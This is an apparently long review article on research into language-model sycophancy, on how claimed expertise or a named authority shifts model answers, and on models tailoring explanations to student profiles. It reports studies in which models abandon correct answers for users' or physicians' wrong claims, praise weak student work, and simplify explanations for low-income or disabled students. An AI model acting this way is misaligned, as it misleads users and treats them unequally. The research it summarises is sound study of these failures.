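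A panel of three other models compared the texts without knowing which prompt had produced each one. The panel saw each pair in both orders and decided by majority. The appeal improved the output in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. Excluding ties, the text written with the appeal won 76.8% of comparisons on average, where 50% would mean no effect. The win rate ranged from 61.8% for translations to 84.0% for essays.

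A win rate measures how often one text was better, not how much better. The appeal also made the texts longer, by an average of 17 words for essays and 66 for incident reports, and the panel tended to prefer longer texts. But length probably doesn't explain the whole effect. When another model compared a sample of the texts on specific points, it rated those written with the appeal as having deeper arguments in the essays, more concrete recommendations in the incident reports and more fluent English in the translations.

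These models could evidently write better answers than they usually did, which is necessary if user effort is to improve the answers. But asking a model to try hard is different from showing that the user has tried hard. "This is important, so do your very best" asks for a better answer, and a user who has made no effort can add it to any prompt. "I've read two articles and made a table of my old results" shows that the user has done some work, but doesn't ask for a better answer. A model trained to follow instructions could therefore respond to the first message and ignore the second.

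Other results from the same study suggest caution in extending the finding. Zhou and Ackerman also asked the models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people or animals, and worked out which outcomes each model ranked highest. They then promised a high-ranked outcome in one prompt and a low-ranked one in the other. The text written for the high-ranked outcome won 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. No combination of model and task showed a reliable improvement, whereas directly asking the models to do well had a large effect.

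Context did matter in one case, when the model was told that winning would fund something harmful. The resulting texts won only 40.5% of comparisons with texts from a prompt that mentioned no funding. A model's output can therefore get worse without any instruction about quality, so signs of a user's effort, or lack of it, might affect quality too.

Earlier models showed a broadly similar pattern. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) put short statements before tasks for five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Statements designed to motivate, such as a promise of a $1,000 reward, had mixed effects on the answers. Statements describing the task as futile or meaningless reliably made answers shorter and lowered a model judge's scores for effort and performance. One included the words "no point in trying hard", which is close to an instruction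 to do less, so the results are weak evidence that a user who merely sounds uninterested gets the same treatment.

### Effort over a whole conversation

Much of the effort people put into using a chatbot comes after the first reply. *The AI Fluency Index* (Anthropic, 2026) covers 9,830 Claude conversations, each with several exchanges, from one week in January 2026. Anthropic used a classifier to detect 11 behaviours that the company takes as signs of skilled use, such as stating a goal or checking a fact. Users built on earlier replies to refine their work in 85.7% of the conversations. These conversations contained an average of 2.67 of the other behaviours, compared with 1.33 in the rest, and their users were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning.

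Anthropic advises people to stay in the conversation and treat the first answer as a starting point. The data describe what users did, not how good the answers were, so they can't show whether this is good advice, though it may well be. Longer conversations also give people more chances to show any behaviour, so someone who sends ten messages is more likely to question something than someone who sends two, even if both are equally critical readers.

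In the January usage data, Claude judged 67% of conversations on Claude.ai successful, against 49% of the single exchanges that came through the interface for software developers. Anthropic suggests that going back and forth may help because people can clarify what they want and correct mistakes. But much of the developer traffic is automated business tasks, so the two groups differ in far more than the number of exchanges.

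Good answers may also cause engagement rather than result from it. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026) found that when a model asked a question that showed curiosity, the user's next message tended to be more engaged. The study compared similar conversations to reduce other differences, but it notes that the user's existing interest or the complexity of the task could have influenced both the model's question and the user's reply. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) similarly points out that conversation length depends partly on the answers people have already received. A person may continue because the replies are useful or because earlier ones were wrong.

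Long conversations can also make a model's answers worse. *KnowMT-Bench* (2025), a test of long answers to factual questions, found that most models did worse on most measures in a conversation than with a single message. In *TurnWise* (2026), models' win rates fell as conversations got longer, though training on conversations with several exchanges reduced the decline. *When History Helps and Hurts* (2026) tested 13 models that handle images or sound as well as text and found that spreading a task over a conversation sometimes improved results and sometimes worsened them. A persistent user may therefore give the model useful information but also make the task harder.

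The closest thing to a direct test keeps the user's last message the same and changes what comes before it. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (Tannenbaum, 2026) used 180 real conversations, half from a commercial collection and half from a public research dataset. GPT-5.4 mini answered each final message three times, once with the full conversation, once with no history, and once with a summary of the history in at most 160 words. The model that wrote the summary wasn't given the final message, so it couldn't tailor the summary to it. GPT-5.5 then judged the answers.

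In 44.7% of cases, after weighting to reflect the two collections, the answers with and without the full conversation differed in a way that could change what the user did. Changes in tone or detail alone didn't count. Answers based on the full conversation also scored higher, averaging 3.80 out of 4, compared with 3.31 for those based on the final message alone. This is expected because a message such as "Which one would you choose?" makes little sense without its context, and GPT-5.5 judged every answer against the whole conversation.

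The summary is more informative about effort. It kept the user's goals, constraints, corrections and unresolved questions, but removed most of the exchange. Answers based on it scored 3.78, almost the same as answers based on the full conversation. If the model had been responding to the user's persistence, removing the exchange might have lowered the score. The result fits better with the idea that earlier messages help because of the information in them.

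It isn't a clean test, however, because a list of rejected options and corrections also suggests an engaged user. Answers based on the summary still differed materially from those based on the full conversation in 30.8% of cases, though they scored about the same. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since Tannenbaum generated only one answer in each condition. The study also excluded high-stakes medical, legal and financial questions, where a difference in quality would matter most.

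*The Prompt Is Not the Query* recommends a further condition that keeps the user's earlier messages and removes the model's replies. This would help show how much of the benefit comes from what the user wrote, but it wouldn't separate the user's effort from the information that effort produced. For the ferritin question, an experimenter could do that by keeping the symptoms, earlier results and final request the same and varying only whether the user mentions having spent the weekend gathering this information. No published study seems to have made this comparison, so whether visible effort itself leads to better answers remains largely untested.

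## Do models agree more readily with users who claim expertise?

An engaged user may also tell the model that its answer is wrong. Whether the model should change its answer depends partly on how likely the user is to be right. Agreeing more often with experts could therefore be good reasoning, sycophancy or some of each. Distinguishing good reasoning from sycophancy requires a standard for how much the model should defer.

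### How much a sound reasoner would defer

Suppose a question has two possible answers. The model assigns its own answer a 70% chance of being right, and the user, who is right 60% of the time on such questions, prefers the other one. The chance that the model is right and the user wrong is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, and the chance of the reverse is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. Given that they disagree, the chance that the model's answer is right is 0.28 ÷ (0.28 + 0.18), or about 61%. The model should therefore keep its answer but express less confidence in it.

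This is Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in the light of new evidence. For two possible answers and a user who disagrees, it gives

new probability = p(1 − r) ÷ [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r]

where p is the model's initial confidence in its answer and r is how often the user is right. If the user is right 90% of the time, the model's answer falls from 70% to about 21%, and the model should switch. Some deference to experts is therefore correct. Treating everyone alike isn't neutral either, because a model that gives both users the same weight will hold out too long against the expert or give in too easily to the other.

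A model usually can't check whether a user is an expert. Suppose half of the people who claim expertise are right 90% of the time and the other half 60%. Users who claim expertise are then right 75% of the time on average, and disagreement from one of them lowers the model's confidence in its answer to about 44%. An unverified claim should therefore carry some weight, but less than a verified one. If the model starts out 95% confident, disagreement from a user who is right 90% of the time lowers its confidence only to about 68%, so it should keep its answer even if the user is an expert. All these figures assume that the user and the model make mistakes independently.

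Many experiments on sycophancy only include users who are wrong, so any deference lowers accuracy, even deference to someone who is nearly always right. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that a change of answer should be judged by the evidence available beforehand, not by whether the new answer is correct. *BASIL* (2025) applies a similar standard by comparing models' revised probabilities with those that Bayes' rule would give. Sycophancy increased the error of models that were already revising their beliefs too much, while it usually happened to bring models that were revising them too little closer to the right figure.

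### Claims of skill with little effect

*When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested seven small models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. Before each question, the user stated an incorrect belief, such as "I believe the right answer is B". The models chose the user's answer 63.7% of the time on average, with individual models ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%.

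In another version, users also described their skill. A beginner might be a "rookie" with little knowledge of the topic, and an advanced user might be a researcher who regularly publishes in the field. Wang and colleagues report that this changed agreement by at most 4.4 percentage points in any model, but their detailed results show larger ranges for two models, 7.2 points for Pythia and 4.5 for Qwen2.5. The results show no general preference for experts. Six of the seven models agreed slightly more with beginners than with advanced users, though in one the difference was only 0.03 points.

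*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, October 2026), a much larger study, reached a similar result. It tested 14 open-weight models, including Llama 4 Maverick and Gemma 4, on about 42,000 factual questions with short answers. Each question was presented alone, with a correct suggestion and with an incorrect one, and the suggestions were worded in 21 ways. The user might claim to be an expert in the area, claim to be an expert in a different area, or say they were not an expert. Average accuracy varied by at most two percentage points between these three versions.

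Other wordings lowered accuracy more. Accuracy fell by 0.29, to 0.28, when the user presented the wrong answer as shared: "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" The model may have taken this as a request to report the group's opinion, so the drop may overstate how persuasive the word "we" is. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the wording may have changed the task. The next largest drop, 0.16, came from attributing the wrong answer to an outside expert.

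Claimed expertise made equally little difference when the user suggested the right answer. This is a weakness by the standard of the updating example, because a model should give an expert's correction more weight than a non-expert's. A model might reasonably discount "I am an expert", since anyone can type it, but a user's admission that they are not an expert should carry some information, because people have less reason to lie about that.

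### Harmful and useful changes of answer

Researchers often measure sycophancy with a single "flip rate", the share of answers that change after the user gives an opinion. This rate can combine changes that harm the user with changes that help. For example, a model might correctly say that a ferritin of 12 is low, then agree with a user who calls it normal. That would count the same as a model wrongly calling it normal and then accepting a doctor's correction.

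Seo and colleagues separate these cases by recording whether the model was right on its own and whether the user's suggestion was right. They calculate four rates, shown here with their averages across models and nine subject areas:

| Measure | Model's answer alone | User's suggestion | Model's new answer | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate | Right | Wrong | Wrong | 19.5% |
| Correction rate | Wrong | Right | Right | 52.8% |
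| Regression rate | Right | Right | Wrong | 4.5% |
| Self-correction rate | Wrong | Wrong | Right | 9.6% |

Each rate uses only the questions that fit its starting conditions. For the sycophancy rate, the researchers take the questions that a model answered correctly on its own, add a wrong suggestion and calculate the share of answers that become wrong. The regression rate measures how often a model abandons a right answer even though the user agrees with it, which gives some idea of how often answers change for reasons other than deference.

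The models accepted correct suggestions far more often than they abandoned correct answers. On their own, they averaged about 57% accuracy. At these rates, accuracy would rise to roughly 64% if users' suggestions were right half the time, regardless of whether the model was right. Real users would probably help less, because they tend to struggle with many of the same questions as models. Still, a model that ignored every suggestion would lose this benefit.

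Larger models had lower sycophancy rates, but their self-correction rates did not consistently improve. The lower sycophancy rates don't prove that larger models give the user's opinion less weight. In the updating example, a model that is 95% sure keeps its answer against the 90% user, while one that is 70% sure gives it up, though both treat the user's opinion as equally strong evidence. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) similarly points out that a released model may change its answer less often than the version before its later training, while giving the user's claim just as much weight.

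### Physicians, professors and students

Other studies find that a person's status matters a great deal. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B on questions from medical licensing exams. After the answer options came a hint in the form "A person who is Board-Certified Physician thinks the answer is B". For a given question, the hint always named the same wrong option but attributed it to a first-year medical student, a third-year student, a chief resident or a physician.

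With the physician's hint, accuracy fell to 15% for Llama, 29% for Qwen and 34% for Gemma. The first-year student's hint had almost no effect. The exact size of the drop is unclear because the paper describes the questions as ones each model had answered correctly without a hint, but also reports a baseline of roughly 60%. From either baseline, the drop is many times larger than the effect of claimed expertise in Seo and colleagues' study.

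Two of the same researchers had earlier tested correct hints as well. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) gave 11 models questions in algebra, law and medicine, with hints from people of four ranks in each field. They highlight an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which answered 54.3% of the medical questions correctly on its own. A right answer from a board-certified physician raised its accuracy by 38.1 points, and a wrong answer lowered it by 35.6. If the physician were right 90% of the time, this deference would raise the model's accuracy to about 85%, a gain that a test with only wrong hints would miss.

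That model is one of the clearest cases, but some others gave odd results. Qwen 2.5 14B became 11 to 19 points more accurate on algebra when someone endorsed a wrong answer, which deference can't explain. Mammen and colleagues took each answer from the probabilities the model assigned to the option letters, without letting it write out any reasoning, so adding a line to the prompt may have changed some answers for reasons unrelated to rank.

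### Why the studies disagree

Joswin and colleagues give three reasons why their result differs from that of Wang and colleagues. Their titles, such as "board-certified physician", carry recognised social authority, whereas "beginner" and "advanced" only describe skill. Their titles also matched the subject of the questions, while they say Wang and colleagues paired skills and subjects at random. Finally, their hints came from a third person, and a model may discount what users say about themselves.

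Wang and colleagues' data provide a partial test, because they also ran their skill descriptions in the third person. These are the rates of agreement with the wrong answer in the four models that developers had trained to follow instructions:

| Model | User is a beginner | User is advanced | Someone else is a beginner | Someone else is advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43.0% | 39.5% | 23.5% | 34.1% |
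| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.7% | 45.8% | 23.9% | 35.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.6% | 61.9% | 39.5% | 45.5% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 77.9% | 77.8% | 51.4% | 60.6% |

When the opinion belonged to someone else, agreement was 6 to 11 points higher if that person was described as advanced rather than as a beginner. Skill can therefore have an effect without a recognised title. Random pairing of skills and subjects can't fully explain the null result for users, because Wang and colleagues built the third-person descriptions in the same way. The other three models, which lacked this training, showed no consistent pattern.

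All four models in the table agreed more with a user who claimed to be a beginner than with a third person described as advanced. They seem to have given the user's opinion considerable weight regardless of the user's claimed skill. That would help explain why claiming expertise increased agreement so little, but such weighting is hard to justify.

Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, tested how models respond when users themselves claim a title relevant to the subject. They gave five open-weight models 500 medical questions, with users who introduced themselves as physicians, nurses, medical students or laypeople. A physician's message might begin "As a board-certified physician, I can tell you that", followed by a false claim. The false claim came either with the original question or as a challenge after the model had answered correctly. Including repeated runs, the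 experiment had 1.2 million trials.

The models gave in to the false claim at these rates:

| User's stated role | Claim made with the question | Claim made after a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Layperson | 2.01% | 5.05% |
| Nurse | 2.24% | 5.77% |
| Medical student | 2.98% | 8.15% |
| Physician | 2.91% | 9.01% |

After accounting for differences between questions and models, Ping and colleagues estimate that a model's odds of giving in to a challenge were 2.62 times as high when the challenge came from a physician as when it came from a layperson. The raw difference, though, was only about 4 percentage points. When the claim came with the question, as in Seo and colleagues' experiment, the difference was 0.9 points, so the two studies contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest.

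Individual models differed widely. A 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 gave in to 9.78% of laypeople's challenges and 20.81% of physicians', whereas GPT-OSS-120B gave in to 0.33% and 0.50%. The models also didn't always defer more to users with greater medical competence. On average they deferred more to students than to nurses, and two of them deferred more to students than to physicians.

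GPT-OSS-120B also judged whether each model had given in, so its judgements could have been biased towards its own answers. They closely matched those of human annotators overall (kappa of 0.866), so any such bias probably doesn't explain much of the result.

Citing evidence is also different from claiming authority, and the effect of invented sources depended on when users cited them. When users challenged a correct answer, the models gave in 8.69% of the time if the user cited nothing, 6.63% if the user cited one invented article, and 5.67% if the user appealed to several invented guidelines. When invented sources came with the original question, they raised the rate from 1.99% to as much as 3.08%. Records of the models' reasoning suggest that they examined the invented evidence more closely after they had already given an answer.

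Seo and colleagues offer another reason for the disagreement. Earlier studies often used questions that look factual but are open to dispute, such as who the father of physics is, and it would be reasonable to give an expert's view more weight on these. But the exam questions used by Joswin and colleagues each had one answer marked correct, and models still deferred strongly to the physician. Mammen and colleagues found that models changed their answers most on algebra, where there is little room for dispute. Disputable questions may increase deference, but they can't account for the whole effect.

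Seo and colleagues didn't entirely avoid the problem either. On one of their most vulnerable questions, which asked what sort of creature a water moccasin is, a wrong suggestion changed 84.4% of the initially correct responses. A water moccasin is a snake, a reptile and a viper, so the supposedly wrong suggestion might also have been true.

The evidence best fits a distinction between the user's expertise and a third person's. A user's claim of expertise usually has a small effect on whether the model agrees, though the effect can be larger in medicine and in particular models. The stated rank of someone else can have a very large effect. A direct test would use the same questions and attribute the same right and wrong answers to a physician, varying only whether the physician is the user or someone else.

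### Outside sources and the user

If models respond to the rank of someone other than the user, the same weakness could affect how they handle search results and documents. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) compared two ways of supporting the same wrong answer to trivia questions. One prompt attributed the answer to "the verified source". In the other, the user claimed to be a domain expert who was "pretty sure" of it. The eight models tested included GPT-5.4, Grok-4.20 and Gemini-3.1-Pro.

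The note about a verified source overturned 45% to 88% of previously correct answers in seven of the eight models. Most models followed the source more often than they followed the expert user. OLMo-2 responded about equally to both, and neither made Gemini-3.1-Pro choose the wrong answer more often. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because "verified" expresses more certainty than "pretty sure", and Seo and colleagues found that expressed confidence has a strong effect. The study also didn't include a user who made no claim of expertise, so it can't show how much the claim itself added.

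Kumar and Chopra then altered the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes while processing text. In Qwen3.5, removing a pattern associated with sources lowered agreement with a wrong source by 69.6 points and with a wrong user by 16.8 points. Removing a pattern associated with users lowered agreement with a wrong source by 10.8 points and with a wrong user by 41.6 points. Deference to sources and deference to users are therefore at least partly separate, so training a model to resist its users may leave it vulnerable to misleading web pages.

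Shapira and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6 by suggesting the wrong answer that another model had picked as most plausible. Suggestions from credible outside sources changed more of the models' answers than suggestions from users, which changed more than suggestions from a neutral third party. The models also followed a source more often when the prompt said the source had been right on a larger share of past questions. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually chose the source's.

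These results suggest that deferring to the user is partly in-context updating, in which a model revises its answer because of information in the prompt. On this view, a model is sycophantic when it gives a user's unsupported opinion too much weight. To test the more usual account, that the model is trying to win approval, Shapira and colleagues told models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The user's wrong opinion had about the same influence in both cases.

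This supports Batzner and colleagues' concern that the word "sycophancy" implies a motive researchers haven't shown. Preference training could still play a role, since it might give a model a tendency to agree that persists when the user can't see the answer.

Reducing sycophancy may also make a model stubborn. In a test where half of the suggestions were right, Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 78% of the time. Opus's lower rate suggests less sycophancy, but the model also adopted answers from credible sources only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet, so it missed useful corrections. Instructions designed to reduce sycophancy lowered both kinds of agreement. Shapira and colleagues therefore recommend measuring warranted changes of answer as well as unwarranted ones.

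A model should also be easier to persuade when it is unsure. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, measured this by asking seven models each question many times before suggesting a different, wrong option. They counted a model as certain if it chose the same option every time. On business questions, GPT-5.4 switched 13.9% of the time when certain and 29.9% when uncertain. A consistent answer can still be wrong, so some of the switches when the model was counted as certain may have reflected appropriate doubt that repeated sampling missed.

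Models generally switched answers more often when the prompt attributed the suggestion to an attending physician or a panel of senior economists. Guo and colleagues call this the effect of the user's perceived expertise, but the expert in these prompts was someone other than the user. On economics questions, the expert wording affected GPT-5.4 mainly when it was less certain, which is roughly how a model should update. The same wording made Mistral 3.2 24B and Qwen 2.5 32B more likely to switch even when they had been certain.

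Guo and colleagues suggest that an assistant for physicians should yield more readily, while a diagnostic tool for patients should stick to its answers. This makes sense where the developer has checked who the users are. In a general chatbot, a patient could make the model more yielding by claiming to be a physician. Patients can also know more than the model about some things, such as their own symptoms, so a model that is firm about a diagnosis should not resist everything the patient says.

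### Praise and correction for novices

A model might instead flatter novices or avoid correcting them, perhaps because criticism seems more likely to discourage them. Wang and colleagues' data show a slight preference for beginners, which fits this possibility but is too small and inconsistent to establish much. Such a bias would differ from the lower accuracy that Poole-Dayan and colleagues found for less educated users, because those users asked questions without suggesting an answer.

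Feedback on people's own work gives more direct evidence. *Beyond Score Accuracy* (2026) compared feedback from language models and university instructors on the same students' answers. For answers that instructors had given 0 to 2 points, 47% to 57% of the models' feedback included praise, compared with 22.6% of the instructors' feedback. Only 5% to 7% of the models' feedback pointed out misconceptions, compared with 31.5% of the instructors'.

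The models suggested improvements in 60% to 77% of their feedback to weak students, compared with 3.3% for instructors. They also praised weak answers less often than answers overall, so they weren't simply withholding criticism. The main problem seems to be that a student could receive encouragement and advice without learning what they had misunderstood. Because the students' work differed, these figures don't show that a model would treat the same answer differently if a novice had written it.

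In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) gave GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two Llama 3 models 600 essays by eighth-grade students and told each model to act as an English teacher. They used the same essays whether the instructions left the student undescribed or added a description, such as having a learning disability, being unmotivated, or falling below the standards of the class.

The pattern reversed for some descriptions. Students described as unmotivated received more enthusiastic comments, such as "I love this example!", while those described as motivated received more direct and demanding criticism. Students described as having a learning disability received feedback in simpler language, with more praise and fewer comments on their reasoning. Gentler feedback of either kind could deprive a student of criticism that would improve the essay.

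But low achievement had nearly the opposite effect. The models gave students described as low achievers brief corrections, often about spelling, in a more disapproving tone. They gave students described as high achievers more praise for the same essays and suggested ways to develop their arguments. Signs of lower ability therefore don't always lead to flattery, and the response seems to depend on the particular description and the stereotypes associated with it.

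Tan and colleagues identified these patterns by finding words that distinguished the feedback given under different student descriptions, then measuring how common the 20 most distinctive words were. Describing a student as unmotivated raised the share of such words by 4.3 percentage points, a relative increase of 74%. Part of that increase comes from the method, because the researchers chose the words for being more common in that feedback. The measure also doesn't show whether students would learn less from the feedback. The descriptions came from a simulated teacher's instructions, so the model might respond differently to a student who mentioned being a beginner.

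Some extra encouragement for a novice may also be appropriate. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) sets out a scale for judging excessive praise and gives the highest score to praise that is specific, based on evidence, and suited to the task's difficulty and the person's expected ability. By this standard, a teacher could reasonably call a paragraph impressive for a ten-year-old and ordinary for a journalist. The teacher still shouldn't tell either of them that a faulty argument is sound.

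## When is a simpler answer a worse answer?

Few people would call a teacher unfair for explaining something differently to a ten-year-old and a journalist. A language model's simpler answer may likewise suit the reader, or it may be less useful to them, and it is hard for an outside observer to tell which. Satisfaction ratings, reading levels and counts of facts measure different things, and all of them can miss a single important omission.

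### What people prefer

The main case for tailoring answers to a user's expertise is that people seem to like it. In *ExPerT*, Park, Tark and Gong (2026) recruited 40 people, mostly university students, with backgrounds in chemistry, computer science or business. Everyone worked on tasks in all three fields, so they often asked about subjects they barely knew. For each question, they rated their own expertise on a five-level scale from novice to expert. GPT-4o then wrote one ordinary answer and one that it was told to tailor to that level. Across 1,270 questions, average satisfaction was 3.71 out of 5 for the ordinary answers and 4.36 for the tailored ones.

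In a follow-up, 16 of the participants rated new answers from GPT-5.3 to questions they had asked before. Some answers were tailored to the level the person had reported, and others to a level the system had predicted from the question's wording and how the person typed it.

| Self-rated level | Questions | Not fitted | Fitted to self-rating | Fitted to prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 291 | 3.60 | 4.08 | 4.02 |
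| Beginner | 72 | 3.49 | 4.15 | 3.96 |
| Intermediate | 90 | 3.66 | 3.67 | 3.83 |
| Proficient | 44 | 3.57 | 3.89 | 3.91 |
| Expert | 25 | 3.52 | 4.28 | 4.12 |
| All | 522 | 3.59 | 4.01 | 3.98 |

Both kinds of fitted answer scored significantly higher than the unfitted ones, and the small difference between the two fitted kinds could be chance. Fitting answers to the self-rating helped novices, beginners and experts most and made no difference to intermediate users, perhaps because the unfitted answers already suited them. With only 16 people and 25 expert questions, the figures for each level are rough.

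The experiment also can't show how much the fit itself mattered, because nobody received an answer deliberately written for the wrong level, such as an expert-level answer for a novice. The fitted answers were written with extra instructions, which may explain some of the improvement. The ratings also measure only what people liked. A novice might give the top rating to a ferritin explanation that doesn't mention possible bleeding, because nothing in the text shows that anything is missing.

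Predicting someone's level is harder than asking for it. On the original data, the system's predictions differed from people's self-ratings by 0.4 levels on average, but it had learned from ten of each person's earlier questions and self-ratings. From the text alone, the system mistook a computer science expert for a novice because the expert had asked it to "tell me everything" about two ways of scheduling a computer's tasks. It corrected the mistake when it also had data on how fluently the expert typed the technical terms. But Park and colleagues warn that typing also reflects tiredness, the device and motor impairments, so a system that relied on it could give simpler answers to people who type slowly.

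### Underestimating the user

In *Speaking the Right Language*, Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2025) analysed 25,033 real conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from June 2024 and found that user satisfaction tended to be lower when the assistant assumed less expertise than the user appeared to have. GPT-4 Turbo rated the user's expertise from the user's messages, on the same five-level scale. It then used the assistant's messages to rate both the assistant's expertise and the level of expertise the assistant seemed to assume in the user.

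A model also estimated the satisfaction scores, by applying a rubric to the transcripts, so both sides of the comparison depend on a model's reading of the same conversation. People checked a sample of the labels, but a confound is still possible. A thin, muddled reply could look as if it was meant for a beginner, and it would annoy the user whatever level the assistant had aimed for. Palta and colleagues describe their results as correlational and suggest experiments that vary the assistant's level directly.

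The relationship was also weak. Underestimating the user accounted for about 3% of the variation in satisfaction, and the effect appeared mainly in complex tasks. The expertise labels may also be unreliable. When Park and colleagues tried a similar classifier, its predictions differed from people's self-ratings by 1.3 levels on average, not much better than the 1.6 they calculated for random guessing. Part of the error may come from judging expertise over a whole session, since participants' self-ratings changed from one question to the next.

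Copilot's answers seemed pitched below the user's expertise in 4.2% of conversations and above it in 57.4%. Users, even novices, were generally more satisfied when Copilot seemed proficient or expert. In *ExPerT*, novices preferred answers written for novices. Both results would make sense if novices want expert knowledge explained in plain words.

### Simpler explanations for poorer students

Tailoring is hardest to defend when a model chooses the level from facts that reveal little about what the person knows. *Compounding Disadvantage* tested this with 100 invented student profiles from India and 100 from the United States. A profile might describe a low-income Black man from a rural area who attended a public school and now studies at an Ivy League university. In one task, the model picked the most suitable of five worked solutions of increasing difficulty. In the other, it explained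 a mathematics or science problem, and the researchers measured the explanation's complexity by averaging the scores from three reading-level formulas.

All four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-OSS 20B) gave high-income students more complex explanations than low-income students. The researchers measured these differences with Cohen's d, which divides the gap between two groups by the typical spread within them. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The income effects ranged from 0.21 to 0.81. The largest came from Qwen when it chose among ready-made solutions, while the largest for written explanations was 0.42, from GPT-4o. At the low end of the range, GPT-4o mini wrote at grade 11.1 for high-income Indian students and grade 10.7 for low-income ones.

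Students from rural areas and students at less prestigious colleges also tended to get simpler explanations. GPT-4o mini wrote at a level about three-quarters of a grade lower for disabled American students, though GPT-OSS wrote at a higher one for disabled Indian students. Caste, race, gender, school board and school type had no reliable effect in most conditions after correction for the number of comparisons. The paper calls the language a student was taught in the largest single influence in India, but its effect sizes for language, 0.14 to 0.26, are smaller than several for income.

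The researchers asked the models for an explanation "suitable for this student's background and learning level" but included no grades or earlier work, so the models had only the profile to go on. The results therefore show what these models infer from a profile when they have to choose a level, but not that a user's mention of being poor would lead a chatbot to simplify an answer without being asked.

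Students at the Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs) win their places through a highly competitive entrance examination, and some of the test problems came from that same examination. On these problems, the models gave low- and middle-income IIT students from disadvantaged castes explanations about 0.9 grades simpler than those they gave wealthy peers from privileged castes. Success in the examination is far better evidence of what a student can follow than family income is. Income predicts how well schools have prepared students on average, so relying on it is easier to defend when there is nothing better.

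These results do not show that the simpler explanations were worse. The researchers did not measure what students would learn, and they make no claim about which level is best for learning. Reading level also can't show whether the simpler explanations were worse.

One of the paper's examples shows how misleading reading level can be. A lamp and a capacitor are connected in series to a 200-volt alternating supply. The lamp has 100 volts across it and uses 500 watts, and the student has to find the phase angle, a measure of how far the current and the supply voltage are out of step. Qwen's explanation scored at grade 18.7 for a wealthy IIT student and at grade 8.4 for a disabled, low-income student from a rural area.

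The simpler explanation defined the lamp, the capacitor and the phase angle, then apparently ran out of space before finding the answer. That made it worse for the student, but partly because the experiment limited every explanation to 512 tokens, or somewhat under 400 words. With more space, the same explanation might have been good.

The more complex explanation reached the correct answer, 60 degrees, but got the capacitor's voltage wrong by subtracting the lamp's 100 volts from the supply's 200. The lamp and capacitor voltages peak at different times, so they combine like the shorter sides of a right-angled triangle, and the capacitor's voltage is √(200² − 100²), or about 173 volts. The mistake didn't affect the final answer, but a student who copied the method would get other problems wrong. The explanation also opened with long sentences about the student's prestigious education, which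 would raise its reading level without teaching any physics.

On reading level alone, the wealthy student's explanation comes out ten grades ahead. A physics teacher would probably find something to correct in both.

### What models leave out when they simplify

A better way to judge a simpler answer is to check what it leaves out. In *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, Panigrahi and August (2026) had models rewrite expert-written answers to 98 scientific questions for five audiences, from a college student to a senior researcher. They tested GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3.1, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with and without extended reasoning. For each version, they measured its length and the share of its words not on a list of familiar words, and had GPT-4.1 count its separate facts.

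The college student's version contained fewer facts than the next version up for 72% to 82% of questions, depending on the model. But the number of facts rose at all four steps for only 14% of questions with GPT-5 mini and 43% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning. If each step were a coin toss, this would happen for about 6% of questions. The models therefore tended to put more facts in the harder versions, but moving up a level did not always add facts.

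Panigrahi and August count it as a success when an answer at a lower complexity level contains fewer facts. They first tried the idea on 16 people, who used a chatbot with a complexity slider to explore unfamiliar scientific topics. When lowering the level, all 16 wanted less jargon, and 13 also wanted less information. So leaving out facts can be part of what people are asking for. But Panigrahi and August didn't check whether readers needed the missing facts, or whether the remaining ones were still correct. By their measure, a reply about ferritin that left out the name of a follow-up test would count the same as one that left out the possibility of bleeding.

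The results suggest that a model can use simpler words and still give as much information. Without extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 used less jargon in the college student's version than in the next one up for all 98 questions, but it included fewer facts for only 79 of them. For the other 19, the college student's version had at least as many facts, though they may not have been the same ones.

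The short ferritin reply that scored at grade 1.8 is another example. It didn't mention bleeding as a possible cause, but its simple language wasn't the reason. Adding "One cause can be slow bleeding in the gut" fills the gap and lowers the grade to about 1.5, because the new sentence uses short words.

Leaving something out can still be right when the full answer is too hard to follow. Suppose a technical reply makes all four important points about the ferritin result, but the reader understands only two of them. A plainer reply that makes three points clearly would be more useful, even though it would score lower on a checklist. A plain reply that makes all four points clearly would be better than either.

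### What developers say they want

Anthropic's rules allow Claude to use plain language but not to leave out substance. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of how its models should behave, Askell and Carlsmith reject help that is "watered-down" or that hedges everything. They want Claude to speak frankly and treat people as intelligent adults who can decide what is good for them. A reply that left out the risk of bleeding to avoid worrying a user who seemed uneducated would be hard to reconcile with this.

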